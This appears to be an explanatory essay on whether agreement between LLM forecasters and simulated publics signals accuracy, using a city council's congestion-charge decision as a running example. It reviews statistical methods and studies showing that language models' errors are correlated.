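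To look for an effect of the method, officials could have the adviser and the simulated public forecast both public support and traffic reduction for 50 past measures. If the two sets of support forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, but each predictor's support forecasts track its own traffic forecasts almost as closely, both sets may reflect general approval of the measures. Officials would have to compare this pattern with the real outcomes, because measures that cut traffic may in fact be more popular.

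The council could check the answer with a method that doesn't use a language model, such as a telephone survey of randomly chosen residents or a simple statistical forecast based on votes in other cities. The strongest check is a survey or referendum six months after the charge starts, but that comes too late for the decision. A survey today would measure something slightly different, because residents may change their minds once the charge begins.

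Some checks only look different from the method they are meant to test. A focus group that has just read the adviser's report relies on the same evidence as the report, and paid online respondents may use a language model to write their answers. Asking another model to judge whether the simulated residents sound right repeats the same method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. It used human ratings of 2,500 responses as the main standard, because model judges might share biases with the models they rated.

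Human raters aren't a perfect standard either. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that four model judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians in judging whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty. But the two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.47 on 50 items), so the size of the judges' error depends partly on which clinician we treat as right.

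### How researchers check their simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to simulate human behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective assessment, including 15 that used nothing else. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence.

Others have said the 15 rest on plausibility alone, which is roughly right. Subjective assessment includes asking experts, paid online workers or another language model whether the simulated behaviour is believable, and noting that the results resemble a familiar social pattern, such as people mixing mainly with those who share their views.

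This kind of resemblance is weak evidence because the model may only be reproducing a pattern described in its training data, such as the rise in support in Stockholm. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage.

Believability is also weak evidence about the quantity that matters to a decision. When researchers statistically compared simulated conversations with real ones, they often found clear differences that human readers miss, such as longer and more polite replies. But even a perfect match in style wouldn't show that the council's 56% is right. Larooij and Törnberg want validation to target the behaviour that a simulation is supposed to explain. They also found that most studies relied on a single run, so readers can't tell whether a second run would give the same result.

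Their counts are limited because one person classified all the studies and the review left out simulations whose agents don't interact, which would exclude the council's 1,000 separate personas. But validation practice doesn't look much better elsewhere. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers validated measurements made with language models inconsistently and to a limited extent, even in top journals.

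Some researchers do use outside evidence. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) score predictions about AI policies against public records and human annotations. They also have a language model label thousands more cases, but use those labels only for training and similar purposes, not for the main scores.

### Cheap checks that can reject a simulation

Collecting enough human answers to validate a simulation can cost as much as the survey it would replace. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) therefore proposes two checks that need few or no human answers. In the study, language models rated how much various claims could harm particular groups on a six-point scale, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person.

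The first check is for logical consistency. If simulated women rate a claim at 2 on average and simulated men at 4, the average person's rating can't be 5. The average fell between the two groups on at least 80% of claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. In a stricter test, the researchers looked for a single mix of men and women that could explain the averages across a whole topic, and found one in just 19 of the 96 combinations.

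The looser test may be too strict for models that give men and women nearly the same answers. If a model draws its answers for men, women and the average person from the same distribution, random variation alone puts the average person's answer outside the gap between men's and women's answers about two times in three. Some failures may therefore come from models that understate the difference between men and women, which is a fault on divisive topics but not a contradiction.

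The second check compares the answers with what informed people expect, which is that men and women will agree that a circle is round but differ over claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate differences between men and women, while newer models tended to erase them on divisive topics.

The two checks can also give opposite results, because a model can match the gap between two groups while getting both groups' levels of support wrong. Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims. On other claims, the fine-tuned model met both expectations, and its gaps between men and women matched those in a small human survey on every topic. But it passed only 19% of the looser consistency tests, compared with 44% for ordinary persona prompts.

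The council could run checks like these in an afternoon. Personas who drive to work every day should support the charge less than personas who cycle, and hardly any persona should support a charge of €100 per trip. If most do, officials can discard the simulation without paying for a survey. For the consistency check, they would have to ask the model separately about an average resident, because the 56% is calculated from the personas' answers and will always fall between the figures for drivers and non-drivers.

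Passing doesn't show that the simulation is accurate, and Neumann and colleagues claim only that passing demonstrates "fundamental viability". Suppose half the personas drive, and 45% of drivers and 67% of non-drivers support the charge, which gives the council's 56%. If the real figures are 35% and 57%, actual support is 46%. The simulation would give a plausible average and show drivers as less keen, but it would wrongly report majority support.

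A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose accurate simulations pass a set of checks 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 60%. If a simulation has a 50% chance of being accurate before the checks, a pass raises that chance to 60% and a failure lowers it to 20%. In an earlier version of the paper, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) warned against optimising a model directly for the consistency test, because a measure loses its value once it becomes the target. If officials keep rewriting the prompts until the checks pass, inaccurate simulations will pass almost as often as accurate ones, and a pass will provide almost no evidence of accuracy.

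## Can accuracy be estimated from agreement without an answer key?

Suppose the adviser and the simulated public have both answered 10,000 past questions like the council's, and nobody has checked the answers. The two match on 96% of the questions. That would happen if each were right 98% of the time with unrelated errors. It would also happen if each were right only 70% of the time, with an error correlation φ of about 0.91. If half the measures became popular, and each predictor were equally accurate on popular and unpopular ones, the counts would be as follows:

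| Accuracy of each | φ | Both yes | Both no | Answers differ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 | 4,804 | 4,804 | 392 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 4,804 | 4,804 | 392 | 2,804 |

Only the last column differs, and filling it in requires an answer key. Two predictors that each have accuracy a disagree on a share 2a(1 − a)(1 − φ) of yes-or-no questions. The officials know this share but neither a nor φ, so they can't work out the accuracy. An accuracy of 90% with φ = 0.78 would fit the observed share just as well.

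Whenever the two predictors' answers differ, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy can't be above about 98%. But there is no useful lower limit, because they could be wrong every time they agree. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this approach to find every evaluation that is logically consistent with a set of judges' answers, including those in which the judges' errors are correlated. To get a single estimate, researchers need a further assumption, usually conditional independence.

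### Estimating error rates by iteration

Medical records contain mistakes, and often nobody knows the patient's true condition. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for every item, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates, as the data-labelling company Toloka describes in its software documentation. It commonly starts by treating the majority's answers as true, and it repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

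In a simplified version, yes and no are equally common and each predictor has a single accuracy. Three predictors with unrelated errors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Scored against the majority, they seem to be right 89%, 85% and 77% of the time. The next pass uses those scores. When the first predictor disagrees with the other two, the majority's answer gets a probability of only 70%, because the first predictor has the best score. This changes the estimates to 88%, 82% and 72%. Further passes, still without an answer key, bring them to the true 90%, 80% and 70%.

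This works because an accurate predictor agrees more often with everyone. If errors are unrelated, each pair satisfies

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would also solve them, so we have to assume the predictors are better than chance.

Now suppose the three predictors are an adviser that is right 90% of the time and two simulated publics that are each right 70% of the time. Both publics run on the same model, and their errors are correlated at 0.8 with each other but uncorrelated with the adviser's.

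| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 90% | 70% | 68% |
| First simulated public | 70% | 96% | 96% |
| Second simulated public | 70% | 96% | 96% |

The method ranks the best predictor last. Its wrong estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of answers, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem.

The same thing happens with real language models. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, gave 160 multiple-choice questions from the academic test MMLU to 13 agents built on five language models. Some agents were personas and others could look up documents. The six agents that ran on Llama 3.2 were the weakest, with accuracies of 43% to 49%. Dawid and Skene's method tended to rank less accurate agents higher, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between estimated and true accuracy.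 Its answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 62% for a simple majority vote, and they matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of questions. The same code beat the majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the correlation between the real agents' errors caused the failure.

Berti-Equille then reduced the weight of agents that shared a model, so that each family counted as roughly one vote. This raised accuracy to 72% without an answer key. A version that inferred the groups from the answers alone ranked the agents almost correctly. But the correction helps only if the largest family is weaker than the rest. On MMLU, it usually lowered accuracy when the largest family was the most accurate.

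Berti-Equille tested whether two statistics computed only from the agents' answers could distinguish these cases. Across 2,852 combinations of agents and tests, both did little better than chance. The agents agreed about as much on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, as they did on MMLU, yet the correction helped on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA. On three of the four tests, 20 questions with known answers were enough to pick a single agent that beat every method of combining the agents' answers.

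These agents ran on small models, but larger ones don't seem to satisfy the independence assumption any better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies.

### Two predictors in two kinds of city

The council has only two predictors, which makes the problem harder. Their yes-or-no answers fill a four-cell table with a known total, so only three cells are free to vary. Even with conditional independence, there are five unknowns: each predictor's accuracy on popular measures, each predictor's accuracy on unpopular measures, and the share of measures that become popular. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of infected foot wounds, had the same problem with two laboratory tests. Many sets of accuracies fitted the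 same table almost equally well, so the researchers used a model with a third test.

In 1980, Hui and Walter found another solution by using the same two tests in two populations. For the council, these could be dense cities and car-dependent ones. The two tables supply six free numbers, and there are also six unknowns, the same four accuracies plus the share of popular measures in each kind of city. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* counts seven knowns and seven unknowns for three tests in one population.

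Hui and Walter's design makes three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists. The condition must be more common in one population than in the other, the tests must work equally well in both, and their results must be conditionally independent given the true state. If p is the share of popular measures, s₁ and s₂ are the chances that each predictor says yes to a popular measure, and f₁ and f₂ are the chances that each says yes to an unpopular one, then

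share on which both say yes = s₁s₂p + f₁f₂(1 − p).

Multiplying s₁ by s₂, and f₁ by f₂, is valid only if the errors are independent within each group.

Suppose both predictors are right 70% of the time on popular and unpopular measures alike, with their errors correlated at φ = 0.5 within each group. In dense cities 80% of measures become popular, and in car-dependent cities 20% do. Hui and Walter's equations then have a solution that fits both tables exactly but puts each predictor's accuracy at 88% instead of 70%, and the shares of popular measures at 66% and 34% instead of 80% and 20%.

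*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that when tests are generally positively correlated, this kind of analysis overestimates their accuracy. The study found no convincing sign of correlated errors among its own genetic tests, so assuming independent errors can sometimes be reasonable. That assumption is much less plausible for an adviser and a simulated public that run on the same model.

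Including the dependence in the equations doesn't solve the problem, because it adds at least two unknowns, one for popular measures and one for unpopular ones. There are then at least eight unknowns but only six numbers. Adding a third kind of city would give nine unknowns and nine numbers, but the equations still wouldn't have a unique solution. Each table mixes the same two patterns of answers, one for popular measures and one for unpopular ones, and many different pairs of patterns can produce the same three mixtures.

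With more predictors, researchers can model some of the dependence between them. Four predictors in one population give 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves enough to add dependence between a few suspect pairs. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* did this for four algorithms that look for pneumonia in patients' records. But researchers have to choose the form of the dependence, and that choice matters. One common model lets cases vary smoothly in difficulty, while another assumes that there are some cases that all the predictors get right and that they can err on the rest.

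Albert and Dodd compared such models and found that they gave substantially different estimates of accuracy, according to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. With ten or fewer tests, the data were seldom enough to identify the right form of dependence. Later simulations by Erosheva and Joutard confirmed this. The review suggests obtaining true answers for some of the cases.

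### Copies that disagree as often as they err

The strongest evidence that accuracy can be estimated from agreement comes from image recognition. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks with the same design on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting values or the order of the images. They then measured how often the two networks labeled new images differently. If each network is wrong on a share e of the images, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2e, but it was usually close to e.

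Networks trained on 10,000 small photographs had an average error rate of 33.7% and a disagreement rate of 30.7% when only their starting values differed. When their training images differed as well, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks of different sizes and settings.

This result doesn't require independent errors. If two predictors are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, they disagree on 10% only if their errors are correlated, with φ at about 0.44. At φ = 0.8 they disagree on 3.6%, so someone who used disagreement to estimate error would put each predictor's error rate at 3.6% instead of 10%.

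Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error, on average, if a large collection of such copies is well calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that when 70% of the copies say yes to a question, the correct answer is yes 70% of the time. Two random copies disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of these questions. A random copy is wrong when it says no and the answer is yes (0.3 × 0.7) or when it says yes and the answer is no (0.7 × 0.3), which also adds up to 42%. But if the correct answer is yes for only 40% of these questions, the error rate rises to 54% while disagreement stays at 42%.

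Calibration means that whenever every copy agrees, the shared answer is right. People using the council are trying to find out whether those answers are right, so they can't assume calibration.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels for that data, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity in the final version of their paper, but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and worse again on images from a different source. They confirmed that error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, but they dispute that the proposed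 calibration measures explain this.

The proof also covers a single model that picks its answers partly at random. Officials could run the adviser twice on each of many past questions. If its answers were calibrated in this sense, the rate at which the two answers differed would equal its error rate. A biased adviser, which repeats its mistakes, would be wrong more often than its two answers differed.

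### Carrying accuracy over to new data

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied how the accuracy of hundreds of neural networks changed between data with known correct labels and different data, such as the same kind of photographs in fog. On many pairs of datasets, plotting each network's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the original data gave a nearly straight line, after a standard rescaling. Plotting the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way gave almost the same line.

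Researchers can therefore find the line from agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from known accuracy on the old. If pairs of networks that agree on 90% of the old images agree on 80% of the new ones, a network that is right on 90% of the old images should be right on about 80% of the new. Where the pattern held, these estimates were off by at most two percentage points on average.

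The method's failures can sometimes be detected without labels. On images of tissue from a different hospital, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in the networks' accuracy on the new data. A straight line also explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, and that poor fit was visible without labels. Photographs from wildlife cameras showed a milder form of the problem. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and they did not match for the simpler kinds of program that Baek and colleagues tried.

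Language models can agree too much for the pattern to hold. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined models trained on a large amount of data and then adjusted lightly for one task. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of the examples used for the adjustment kept agreeing on new data even as they became less accurate, so their agreement made them look more accurate than they were. Estimating accuracy from agreement worked more reliably when each copy started with a different random final layer, the part that turns the model's internal calculations into an answer.

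For questions about Amazon reviews, estimates from copies with different final layers were off by about 6% of the true score, while estimates from copies trained on different selections of examples were off by 16%. The method also worked on language tasks with copies made from several different base models. These were small, early models such as GPT-2. Personas that differ only in their prompts are even more alike than the copies trained on different selections of examples, for which the method failed.

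Recent work on larger language models mostly has the more modest aim of flagging doubtful answers or replacing some human labelling. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run one model's answer through a second model and measure how improbable the text is under the second model. They designed this to catch the first model's confident errors. It should work when the second model favours the correct answer, but a second model with the same misconception is unlikely to rate the wrong answer as improbable.

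*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) compared the majority vote of eleven language models with human labels on several collections of texts, including news articles and film reviews. The majority often came close to the best single model, and in one comparison it ranked fourth, ahead of seven of the eleven. This is useful evidence for similar tasks, where most of the models were already accurate. But the researchers needed human labels to establish this, and the council can't assume that forecasting public support is equally easy.

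### Answers that are more popular than people expect

All these methods use many questions to learn about the predictors. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that works on one question at a time and can overrule the majority. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

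Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't, and that people know these figures and initially consider both possibilities equally likely. Those who lean towards yes will then predict 78% yeses on average, and those who lean towards no will predict 66%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% say yes, and the average prediction is 73%. "No" is more popular than predicted, so the rule correctly chooses it. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes against an average prediction of 77%, and the rule would choose yes.

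Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The rule also improved judgments of whether artworks cost more than $30,000. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knows that most art is cheap, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrects for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes for "expensive" instead of 50%.

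The proof assumes a very large group whose members each have a separate piece of evidence, with the pieces independent of one another given the true answer. Members must also understand how common each kind of evidence would be under either answer. Prelec and colleagues show that the rule can still work despite some failures of reasoning. For example, people who predict an even split because they have no idea how others will answer only move the rule's result closer to the majority's. But if the available evidence is misleading, the rule will give the answer that fits it.

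In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the rule to language models. They proved that if the models' errors are conditionally independent, the rule gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. In a simulation with four models that were right 60% to 90% of the time on two-option questions, the rule was right 80% of the time and majority voting 85%. They also proposed an "inverse" version, which estimates the expected votes as if the other models had answered differently. With four real models, this version beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on three datasets.

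This gain may disappear when dependence is stronger. When Berti-Equille tried the inverse rule on the 13 agents described above, it was not significantly better than majority voting on any of the four tests. On TruthfulQA it was right 53% of the time, compared with 65% for the majority.

Neither study really tests the original rule, because nobody asked the models to predict one another's answers. Ai and colleagues calculated the expected votes from how often the models gave the same answer across a whole dataset, after shuffling the options. An average over many questions can't show that one question is misleading, as people's predictions did for the question about Philadelphia.

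The council could ask each persona whether most residents will support the charge and what share of the other personas will say yes. If 56% said yes but the personas predicted 70% on average, the rule's answer would be no. Among real residents, a gap like that could mean the doubters know something the others don't, such as how bad the buses are in the outer districts. Personas get both their answers and their predictions from the same model, so the ones who say no have no extra knowledge of this kind.

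## Why do language models make the same mistakes, and how often?

If the council ran the simulated public on another company's language model, the benefit would depend on how often separately built systems fail on the same questions. Software engineers studied this decades before language models existed.

### Some questions are hard for every system

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why teams that never communicate still write programs that fail together. The reason is that some tasks are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular task. With the task fixed, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Over all tasks, the probability that both fail is

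mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose θ is 10% for half the tasks and 50% for the other half. Each program then fails on 30% of tasks. If failures were unrelated across tasks, two programs would fail together 9% of the time, but they fail together 13% of the time, which is the mean of θ², (0.01 + 0.25)/2. The extra 4 percentage points are the variance of θ, and they give an error correlation φ of 0.19, even though neither team copied anything. The gap is proportionally wider with five programs, which all fail together on 1.6% of tasks instead of 0.24%.

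A second program helps most if it rarely fails on the tasks that are hard for the first. If it failed on 50% of the first program's easy tasks and 10% of its hard ones, the two would fail together 5% of the time, which is less often than if their failures were independent. A second language model trained on much the same text is unlikely to complement the first in this way, and a telephone survey is more likely to.

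Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers hoped to make safety-critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. To avoid the work of checking outputs, some also wanted to run two versions on many test cases and treat an output as correct whenever both agreed. The council is tempted to use agreement in a very similar way.

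Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

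Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual error rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when numbers have limited precision. Shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder, or that ordinary testing catches unusual faults but misses common ones. The second explanation may also apply to language models, since developers test them on many of the same public benchmarks.

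Supporters of the method disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 1986 paper concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but that calculations that assume independence overstate the gain. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the assumption to hardware, where redundancy works well because duplicate parts wear out independently, whereas software faults are faults of design. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

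### Choosing the same wrong answer

A question's difficulty explains why two models both miss it, but not why they would choose the same wrong answer when several are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models and three datasets.

Two of the datasets came from public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, 349 models matched on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% for random picks. Almost every pair of models matched more often than chance. One model from Google and one from the company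 Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the match rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, the increase for a shared developer was only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models from different developers that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

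Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the council upgraded both models, it would probably see fewer errors but find the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the two.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for models from the same developer as the grading model.

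More recently, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

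A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, about ten points better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have known which model without an answer key.

The hardest questions show that models can fail together for reasons that have little to do with how their developers built them. Two questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the training text. Models also tended to avoid options such as "both" and "none of the above". In one question, an answer option gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". If the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will all seem to make the same mistake, which may explain a little of the link between accuracy and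 shared errors. Models would also lack information on the council's question, because no text yet records how residents will feel six months after the charge starts.

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so assuming that models pick wrong answers at random may underestimate how often they agree by chance. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this across 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. They then measured the pair's agreement beyond that estimate, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. When they grouped the pairs by how differently the models wrote, the group averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.17.

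Those values are low partly because of the method. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the internet, the correction treats it as a tempting wrong answer and removes its effect from the scores. The scores therefore measure only the errors two models share beyond those common to language models, but both kinds of shared error make the council's agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

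Tieman and Markou also found a sign of shared error that can be measured without an answer key. They compressed pairs of free-form replies into one file, as a zip program does. The file is smaller when the replies have patterns in common. After a correction for the characters used, pairs of models whose replies had the least in common shared about half as much excess error as pairs whose replies had the most. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. The council could use this test to choose a second model, but the link is weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning.

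### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key was the majority label among 100 people.

The average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.39 over all 36 pairs, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. This makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96.

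The judges' agreement still carried information:

| Judges' labels | Items | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| All nine the same | 319 | 90.9% |
| At least one different | 681 | 63.1% |
| All items | 1,000 | 72.0% |

The odds that the panel was right were about 2.6 to 1 overall and 10 to 1 when it was unanimous. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous items, which is odds of about 10,000 to 1. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items, they all gave the same wrong label.

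Kohli also simulated judges with the same error rates but independent votes, accounting for differences in how much people disagreed about each item. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 points above the real one. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of that gap. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could still hold, because θ is the chance that a model fails, and the items that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people. The judges also shared a tendency to label items as contradictions when people did not. "Contradiction" made up 51% of the mistaken labels on items that every judge got wrong, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

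Weighting the votes differently hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's method, which needs no answer key, scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority. Weights based on the judges' known accuracies scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the accuracy of a simple majority and the accuracy expected if the judges voted independently. Weights based on the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

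Changing the instructions didn't help either. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' word choices more random, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Two models from the same family had a φ of about 0.44, while models from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all paired models from different companies, and the highest φ was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors.

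### Larger panels and different targets

Adding many more judges produces little further gain. Li and colleagues gave their 32 judges the same kind of sentence tasks. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a panel of 21 judges at Amazon by giving each of seven models three different prompts. The judges decided whether a product description supports a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand.

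| Task | Judges | Average φ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's three sentence tasks | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Choosing the better of two replies (also Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Three sentence tasks with the larger panel | 32 | 0.43–0.49 (implied) | 2.0–2.2 |
| Checking product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the Amazon study, two judges running on the same model with different prompts had an average φ of 0.53, while judges from different families had 0.34. The council's current set-up, in which one model plays both roles, is closer to the first case. Three different models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. So a second company's model is worth using, even though its errors will be far from independent of the first model's.

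The effective numbers in the table are based on scoring each label as right or wrong. Li and colleagues show that these numbers change if the panel has a different target. Suppose 60% of people choose one label for an item, 30% a second and 10% a third. A judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both wrong when scored against the majority, so their errors look identical. If the goal is to reproduce the 60–30–10 split, their errors are in different directions and partly cancel.

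Li and colleagues estimated that it would take 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people on the three tasks to reproduce the full split as accurately as the 32 models did. It would take 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people to give equally varied errors. The models' errors were more varied than their accuracy suggests because much of the variation did not bring the panel closer to human opinion. For the council's yes-or-no question, the figure based on right and wrong answers is the relevant one. If the council wanted the percentage of supporters, the measure based on the full split would be more relevant.

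Li and colleagues project that doubling the panel to 64 similar models would raise the figures of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 by at most about 0.1. A separate panel of 32 models that judged whether online comments were toxic did even worse, matching the split in human judgments about as well as 1.5 people would.

### Panels that do better than one model

Some researchers report much better results from panels. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller, more varied ones, and found that these panels did better on six datasets. Kohli argues that the two findings are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge. Kohli's own panel also beat its average member, by about 4.5 points on the first sentence task. It barely matched its best member on that task, and did 2.5 to 6.5 points worse than its best member on the other three datasets.

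The relevant comparison depends on whether the user has an answer key. A user with a key can find the best model and use it alone. The council has no key, so for a similar task a vote among several models might be its safest choice, even if the gain is small.

Scarinci and colleagues' panel was 95.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% for its best member. An expert checked 100 of the panel's unanimous labels and found none that needed correcting. This is the strongest evidence here for trusting agreement, though 100 checks with no errors are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

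The comparison with the best judge is biased towards the panel, however. Each product came with a label from the program that had generated its description. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review, so the panel was automatically counted as right on 89% of products. The expert's check of a sample implies that about 2% of all products have a wrong label that the panel agreed with. Correcting those labels would erase the panel's lead only if the best judge had been right on roughly three quarters of them. The lead is probably real but smaller than three points.

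The task may also explain part of the difference from Kohli's results. A product description usually states the relevant fact or leaves it out, so the models have good evidence and make unrelated mistakes that a vote can correct. But when models predict public support, the evidence may mislead them all in the same way.

Agreement between different models also seems more useful than repeated answers from one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples for each question and set-up. In one set of results on the science questions, the model was highly consistent on 77% of the entries and wrong on 48% of those. Models from different providers also shared confident errors more often than expected by chance, so using a second model doesn't fully solve the problem.

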